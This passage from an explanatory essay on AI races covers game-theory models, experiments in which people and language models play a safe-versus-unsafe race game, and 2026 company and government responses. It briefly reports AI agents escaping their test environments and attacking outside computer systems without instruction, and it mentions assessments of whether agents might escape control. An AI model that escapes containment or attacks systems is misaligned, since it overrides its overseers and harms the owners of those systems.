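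An agreement that works at first can also stop working. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that agree to pause while their supply of computing power keeps growing. The longer they pause, the more compute a cheater would have and the faster it could secretly catch up with the leader's frozen technology, leaving the other country less time to notice and respond. In one example, the two countries can sustain the pause for only 18.9 months. But a follower learns partly by copying the leader and has less to copy as it catches up, so the leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead would suggest. Still, a pause that let compute keep growing would need inspections that get faster every year, or a limit on chips.

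## Experiments in which people and language models play the race

The models so far describe what developers would do if they understood their situation and chose well. Researchers have little data on real AI races to check this against, so some have built a small race that two people, or two AI systems, can play in minutes. All the work in this section comes from overlapping teams that include The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University. The work begins with a model of developers who copy each other.

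### Racing by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a hundred developers who race in pairs. They tend to copy whoever is doing better, and occasionally one tries a strategy at random, but they never work out an equilibrium. The model shows which strategies spread.

In each round, a developer works either safely, at speed 1 and at some cost, or unsafely, at a higher speed v and without the cost. Each round earns the developers a little money, more for the faster one, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that works unsafely may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The probability of this setback is r if it works unsafely in every round and r/2 if it does so in half the rounds.

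Some developers always work safely, some never do, and conditionally safe developers start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

Suppose the prize is near, and so large that the money from each round hardly matters. Counting the prize as 1 and adjusting for how quickly each developer finishes, the payoffs are:

- Two safe developers get 1/2 each.
- Two unsafe developers get (1 − r)v/2 each.
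- An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets (1 − r)v, and the safe one gets nothing.

Two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones if r is above 1 − 1/v. But when half the developers are safe, a safe one averages 1/4 and an unsafe one averages 3v(1 − r)/4, so safe work spreads only if r is above 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, all the developers would do better if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work takes over. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because it becomes more likely that an unsafe developer wins.

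Conditional safety doesn't help when the prize is near. A conditionally safe developer falls behind in the first round. If its rival keeps working unsafely, it can then match the rival's speed but never catch up, so it loses the prize. Based on an earlier version of the model, in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), Han and colleagues suggested that announcing that AGI is imminent might itself make developers less careful.

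If the prize is distant, losing the first round barely lowers a developer's payoff. Spread over a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 is worth 0.01 a round, while ordinary earnings in the example are 1 or 2 a round. Two conditionally safe developers stay safe throughout, and an unsafe developer can exploit a conditionally safe rival only once. With these numbers and no outside monitoring, conditional safety beats unsafe work if r is above 25 percent, and unconditional safety does so if r is above 64 percent.

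With a distant prize, the developers may even be too careful. In the same example, with r below 50 percent, they would earn more if they all worked unsafely, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking when conditional safety spreads in that range. However, this advice is based only on the developers' own earnings, and it would be much less attractive if a setback could also hurt the public.

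### The rules of the game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the model into a game for two people. Each player represents a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, and then see what the other chose. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The choices also pay points:

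| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, there is a 20 percent chance that it ends, so it lasts nine rounds on average. When it ends, the player with more steps gets a prize of 100 points, and in a tie each player gets 50.

Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out all of that player's points from the race. The loser keeps its points even if it chose Unsafe in every round. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

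Here is a five-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent. The points for each choice are in brackets.

| Round | Your choice | Rival's choice | Your total steps | Rival's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe (0.6) | Unsafe (2.4) | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe (2) | Unsafe (2) | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe (2.4) | Safe (0.6) | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe (2.4) | Safe (0.6) | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe (1) | Safe (1) | 6.5 | 6 |

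You win by half a step and have 108.4 points, including the prize. You chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so you have a 36 percent chance of losing everything, and your expected payoff is 69.4 points. Your rival keeps 6.6 points for certain.

If your rival had chosen Unsafe in the last round, the race would have ended in a tie, and your rival would have had 58 points with a 36 percent risk of losing them. That is an average of 37.1 points instead of 6.6, which is why a player who is slightly behind is tempted to take risks.

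Both players move forward at least one step every round, and choosing Unsafe adds half a step, so the player who chooses Unsafe more often always wins. The rules therefore guarantee the experiment's finding that winners chose Unsafe more often than losers.

### What an equilibrium player would do

The formulas in the paper give the average payoffs for players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe |
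|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, the game is a Stag Hunt, because each player does best by matching the other.

Players who can respond to each other have more options. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60 percent, the risk of doing this is only 6.7 percent. Always playing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

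Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting Safe and the other Unsafe. At 10 and 60 percent, the equilibrium strategies are the ones that start Unsafe. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and then copy. Part of the reason is that a player who does this against a rival who always chooses Unsafe stays half a step behind, never faces the setback, and collects about 16.6 points for certain. By comparison, two players who always choose Unsafe average 6.8 each.

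If players in an evolutionary version of the game strongly favour the choice with the highest payoff, the predicted rates of Unsafe play are 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three risk levels.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. The rest ran out of time, failed a comprehension test or dropped out for other reasons. Those who finished chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent.

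Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but people did not. At 90 percent, they chose Unsafe more than half the time, although the evolutionary model predicted they almost never would. Adding more randomness to the model brought it closer to the data, but a fit made afterward to only three risk levels is weak support for the model.

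The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing the first results. People in it took more risks, but the groups also differed in other ways. About 69 percent of the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in risk-taking was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and the influence of paired players on each other.

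Attitude to risk didn't predict behaviour either. Before the race, each person chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. This estimate is for players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race.

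Some of this may not be imitation, since two reckless people paired together would produce the same pattern. When the researchers allowed each pair to have its own typical level of Unsafe play, the estimated effect fell by more than half and was no longer clearly different from zero.

The paper's title emphasises falling behind, but the experiment gives weaker evidence that being behind makes people reckless than that raising the risk from 60 to 90 percent made no difference. If both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead, a result that was barely significant. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds were about a fifth higher with a lead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal.

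### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. Five were small or fast models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite. The other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for the Gemini models. The next table gives the rates by risk level where Pham and colleagues report them. Those rates cover the whole race for the language models and the second round onward for people.

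| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk, 10 percent, and almost never at the highest. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33 percent suggests that it also played Safe at 60 percent risk. This is a good policy against a copy of itself, because two players who always make the same choice do better with Unsafe at 10 percent and with Safe at the other two levels. Its Safe play at 60 percent is therefore not evidence that it would be cautious against an aggressive rival.

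Pham and colleagues use "extreme policies" to mean that each language model tended to play nearly every race in the same way, while people varied a great deal. They sorted the human players into four types. About 39 percent were cautious starters, 50 percent started aggressively and responded to their rival, and the remaining 11 percent either took risks to catch up or stuck to their own pattern. By the same criteria, 99 percent of GPT-5-nano's races were of the cautious type, compared with 0 to 2 percent for the Gemini models. Only GPT-5.4-nano showed all four types, and its average was also closest to the human average.

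Some of this difference comes from how the players were sampled. The human sample contains hundreds of different people, while each language model played repeatedly from the same instructions, which is more like having one person play sixty times.

For some models, changing the instructions had a far larger effect than changing the risk level. Pham and colleagues told the models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Switching from the most cautious attitude to the most daring raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of Unsafe play by 98 percentage points, while the rate differed by only about 8 points across the three risk levels. Opus 5 responded strongly to both, and the same switch raised its rate by 82 points. If a company let AI agents make such decisions, a sentence in the prompt could therefore determine whether they competed carefully or recklessly.

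It's also unclear how well the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It correctly recalled the rules 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. The seven may not have made the same mistakes, but a sensible-looking choice is weak evidence that a model understands the race.

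### Races with three to five players

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither became steadily more reckless with more competitors, although Han's model would suggest an increase.

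This test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of competitors, because the payoffs change too. The players divide a fixed amount of income each round, so if everyone plays Safe, each earns 1 point a round with two players but loses 0.2 with five, before counting the prize.

When GPT-5-nano's instructions specified no attitude to risk, it chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time while leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent while last, as one would expect if falling behind encourages risk. But when the instructions described a more daring executive, players in the lead chose Unsafe more often than those behind. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because choosing Unsafe puts a player in the lead, so the leaders are mostly players who were already taking risks.

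### Private danger and a £2 prize

In these games a setback hurts only the player who wins or ties. The winner is left with nothing, while a careful loser still gets about 5 points. A real catastrophe would also hurt a careful competitor, and it could be far worse than losing the race. Even if the setback in the game hit both players, losing would be almost as bad as disaster, equivalent to an enmity of about 0.96. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about developers who would much rather lose than risk extinction.

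In Han and colleagues' evolutionary model, developers didn't become more careful when a disaster could hurt their rivals too. With a near prize, the results barely changed, because a safe developer that loses the race has almost no earnings for a disaster to destroy. With a distant prize, sharing the danger made unsafe work more common. In the example without monitoring, the level of risk at which conditional safety beats unsafe work rose from 25 to 50 percent, because a disaster now also destroyed the careful rival's earnings. These results depend on the model's assumption that a disaster destroys only earnings.

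The stakes were also small. The 100-point prize was worth £2, on top of a fixed £2 for taking part, and the study lasted about 20 minutes. People might be more careful if they could lose a company or their lives, though a prize worth billions would also tempt them more. The players were anonymous and could not negotiate or make binding promises, whereas real developers can talk to each other and to governments. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments give players ways to commit or to slow down together.

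### When everyone shares the loss

Researchers study shared disasters with a separate game, first used for climate change. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a version in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool ends up below 120 units, there is a probability p that all six lose everything they have kept.

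If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40(1 − p) units, which is 36 when p is 10 percent but only 4 when p is 90 percent. When p is above 50 percent, the group does best by reaching the target. It is still an equilibrium for nobody to contribute if p is less than 1, because one player can't reach the target alone. Between 50 and 100 percent, the game is therefore a kind of Stag Hunt, like the choice of whether to pause AI development when p is high. But it has no prize for finishing first, so it tests only how players respond to a shared loss.

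Huynh and colleagues say that human groups in earlier experiments reached the target mostly when the risk was high. People therefore seem to respond to a shared danger at least some of the time, though they didn't respond when private risk in the race rose from 60 to 90 percent. The games are too different to attribute this contrast to whether the danger was shared.

The language models responded much less to risk. Huynh and colleagues tested five, each from a different company: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, where contributing could only lose them money. Several correctly identified which strategy paid more at a given risk but still contributed the same amount.

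Part of this is explained by the original instructions, which said the group "must" reach the target and hinted at an equal split. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from low contributions at low risk to an equal share at high risk. The models' cooperation was therefore mostly a habit rather than a response to risk, though it suited the high-risk game.

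This habit was also fragile in mixed groups. If five players contribute exactly 20 units each and the sixth skips its last contribution of 2, the pool stops at 118 and all six face the disaster. Huynh and colleagues often saw groups of exact contributors fail this way because one player, a different model, stopped contributing in the final round. Groups that had contributed more than their share could absorb the shortfall.

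## What AI companies have done under competition

Unlike players in an experiment, who have little to think about beyond a rival and a prize, an AI company also has to satisfy investors, customers, staff and governments. So when it shortens a test or drops a promise, competition is only one possible cause. Sometimes the company names competition as its reason. This is the most direct evidence, but the company has an obvious motive to blame its rivals for something it would have done anyway.

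### Testing time and spending on safety

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its new models, down from months previously. People familiar with the tests blamed competition, while OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. Both explanations could be true. A shorter test isn't always worse, but automated tests mostly find problems that somebody has already thought of.

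A more serious case followed in 2026. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes emails from two OpenAI employees who worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures. That summer, AI agents at several companies, including OpenAI, escaped from their test environments and attacked outside computer systems without being told to.

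The executives gave the release date as their reason and didn't mention a rival. Joshua Saxe, an executive at an AI security firm, told the newspaper that OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure", but he was judging from outside the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took security concerns seriously. Competition is therefore a possible cause. A company without rivals would also set release dates, but it would lose less by moving them.

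Some former employees blame the companies' broader culture rather than competition alone. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest in the autumn of 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes his view that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that new rules won't help much unless their culture changes too.

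Figures on safety spending are scarce. The best known comes from OpenAI, which promised in July 2023 to give 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount, and OpenAI broke up the team the same month. Demand for chips from OpenAI's product teams is a likely cause of the shortfall, and competition from other companies may have made those products more urgent.

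Even if the company had kept its promise, the promised compute would soon have been a small share of its total. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 20 percent of its compute today equals 5 percent of its compute a year later. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and reducing risks, but he gives no number.

### Promises that depend on rivals

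Several companies have published policies that say which precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Some of these policies let a company relax its precautions if a rival doesn't take them. In April 2025 OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, though it says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

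Anthropic had made the firmest promise. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety measures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, confirms that the commitment covered both development and deployment.

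The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

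Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But Anthropic also wrote in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of a race it expected, before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

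Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons for the change. The first is that dangerous capabilities turned out to be hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The second is that one company may be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. A RAND report found that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

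Both problems would remain if Anthropic had no rivals, but it could then wait for the laboratory trial to finish before building the next model. Competition makes uncertain evidence more dangerous because it leaves less time to improve that evidence.

Anthropic argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe. In the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one developer that slows down does some good, but both models assume that competitors are equally careful at any given speed. Anthropic's argument depends on the company being more careful than those that would take its place, and on its safety research being useful to the rest of the industry. If either is false, a pause by Anthropic would do more good than its policy implies.

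### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with three narrower commitments, which depend on what its competitors do. In these commitments, "highly capable" means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To show by strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
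| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as those competitors | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The second commitment resembles the conditional safety in Han and colleagues' model. But it applies only with strong evidence about every competitor, so a single careless or secretive competitor would release Anthropic from it. The first commitment applies only to a company that is comfortably ahead.

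Anthropic's policy contains no promise to delay in a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the situation that Armstrong and colleagues found so dangerous when teams know each other's strength. But if Anthropic thinks the danger across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that danger, the company must publish its reasoning in a report approved by both its board and the separate trust that oversees it.

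Anthropic has sometimes been more cautious than the policy requires. In the month it dropped the promise to pause, it had its first models of the Mythos class, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It offered them only to selected partners, so that the partners could fix their own systems, and didn't release them generally until June. Amodei says the delay probably used up much of a lead of several months.

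Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed ways Anthropic was speeding up the race, including the new policy, $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility, called the spending ordinary business and argued that Anthropic's costly safety decisions outweighed everything on Calvin's list. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the exchange.

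Withholding Mythos from the public reduced the danger that criminals would use it. But nothing in Amodei's account suggests that this slowed development of the next model, which is the kind of delay the old promise was about.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also make companies safer. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and describes it most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, Amodei says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and companies can copy safety techniques that a rival has published.

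This account comes from the head of a company that benefits from the argument, and no one else can check what the recruits said or how the rivals responded. The evidence that practices spread is firmer. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, describes the assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

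Competition for talent and reputation may have caused some of this, but governments were also pressing for it. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit it held in November 2023, weeks after Anthropic published its first policy. OpenAI and Google might have written theirs without Anthropic's example.

There is also evidence that customers reward looser safety restrictions. Anthropic blocks many biology questions to keep its models from helping anyone make a weapon, but its filters also block a good deal of legitimate research. According to Amodei, competitors sometimes advertise their looser restrictions to win over the customers this affects, which put the stricter company at a disadvantage. A race to the top seems most likely where the safe practice inconveniences users little, as with publishing a policy.

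Amodei acknowledges another difficulty with the argument. A company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Calvin objected to a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this and two other matters on Calvin's list better. If several companies each believe they are the careful one, they all have a reason to hurry. Similarly, in David Tan's model, countries that trust their own safety work gain more by deploying first.

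OpenAI promised a different approach to this problem in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In Armstrong's terms, OpenAI was promising an enmity close to zero towards a careful rival, and a team that doesn't mind losing has no reason to cut corners. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. At the end of 2026 it was still competing hard with Anthropic and Google, so the promise has had no visible effect.

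### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was that the summer's incidents had convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could cause a catastrophe.

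Amodei thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't have done much with the time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or cheat in any serious way, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

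The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
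3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to letting outsiders monitor it first, but left slowing down to an agreement that didn't exist yet. It gave competition as one reason for this order. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

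OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (still often called xAI) supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The companies' support is only limited evidence that they would keep an agreement. Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a company that would break an agreement at the first opportunity could sincerely endorse the idea of one, and it would lose nothing by doing so before any rules existed.

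In November, Amodei went further in his second essay, proposing five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and pacing. He still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly for fear that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. At least among American companies, a law would remove the problem Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping its promise to pause, because none of them could gain an advantage by ignoring the law.

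### What governments agreed to

In May 2026 Trump postponed an order on testing AI models before their release because of concerns that it could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reported. The order he signed in June set up a voluntary review lasting up to 30 days, down from 90 in the previous version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Politico saw the shorter review as a victory for the industry's lobbying, which may have influenced the final text as much as concern about competition did.

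The White House accord of 29 September followed the same approach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It isn't a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of oversight it asks each company to set up:

1. Technical controls inside the company, including monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. Companies should ensure that their models don't break into other systems.
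2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The third layer comes close to the first step in Amodei's plan, but the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. It also doesn't limit the speed of development. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

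The American and Chinese governments have also begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, and Amodei welcomed it. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

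An incident channel could help each government learn sooner that something had gone wrong in the other's laboratories. Neither would learn from it how fast the other was moving, which is what pacing depends on in Fudenberg and Koh's models. The talks are still some distance from Amodei's third step.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI slowed down at least briefly. By the end of September it had paused training of its most advanced model and said it would not release another, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The summer's incidents, which had embarrassed OpenAI more than anyone, are a likelier cause of the slowdown than Amodei's appeal. OpenAI was also seeking at least 30 billion dollars from private investors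 at the time. By mid-November it had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that roughly tied Anthropic's best in rankings by the research group Epoch AI.

Google and Meta signed the accord but released new models, Argon and Wonder, that autumn. The blogger thezvi thought the models might make a slowdown harder by increasing competition from both companies.

Anthropic kept its voluntary promise. On 15 October, it gave six people from METR office space, company computers and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

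A separate team from METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to measure how fast the company was progressing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and concluded that most of it came from using AI to do AI research. Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

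Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, list some reasons for caution. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. METR's own staff disagreed about some of the evidence.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, the last around or after the time of the September essay, and nothing METR published suggests that the company had begun to slow. This doesn't strictly contradict Amodei's call for a slowdown, because the acceleration began long before it and the essay said that pacing didn't mean halting training. Racing models in which each lab fears its rivals would predict this behavior from a company that wants everybody to slow down together.

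Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR had found most informative out of the published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons concern competition, because publication could hurt Anthropic and could also speed up the race. Gan's result on open publication doesn't contradict McCandlish, because it holds only if every lab publishes. If only one did, the others could use its methods while keeping their own secret.

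In Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing their own goals was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

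If limited capabilities keep the risk low, rapid progress will erode that protection. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the February policy, a model capable enough to double the pace of progress would oblige Anthropic to delay if it had a clear lead. OpenAI was level with Anthropic in November, so that commitment would be hard to invoke.

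Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports doubts about whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it needs the company's cooperation for access. METR takes no payment for its work and is funded by donations, but it relies on the companies for access and computing credits. Bank examiners, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, have legal powers that METR lacks. A company under pressure from a rival could end the arrangement as easily as it dropped its promise to pause.

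Other critics reject Anthropic's strategy. On 18 November, as the company prepared to go public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the February decision as part of their case. Those who signed included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably had different reasons for signing. METR's measurements fit the charge of racing, but they cover only Anthropic, because it was the company that let METR make them.

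## Why developers care who wins

Developers often defend racing by arguing that somebody worse would otherwise win. Anthropic makes this argument about the Chinese government, and several AI companies began with a version of it about an older company. The amount of danger this argument can justify depends on the developer's enmity, meaning how bad it considers a rival's safe victory.

### How much danger a better chance of winning is worth

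Count your own safe victory as 1 and a catastrophe as 0, so that a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e. If w is your chance of winning and p is again the probability of catastrophe, your expected payoff is

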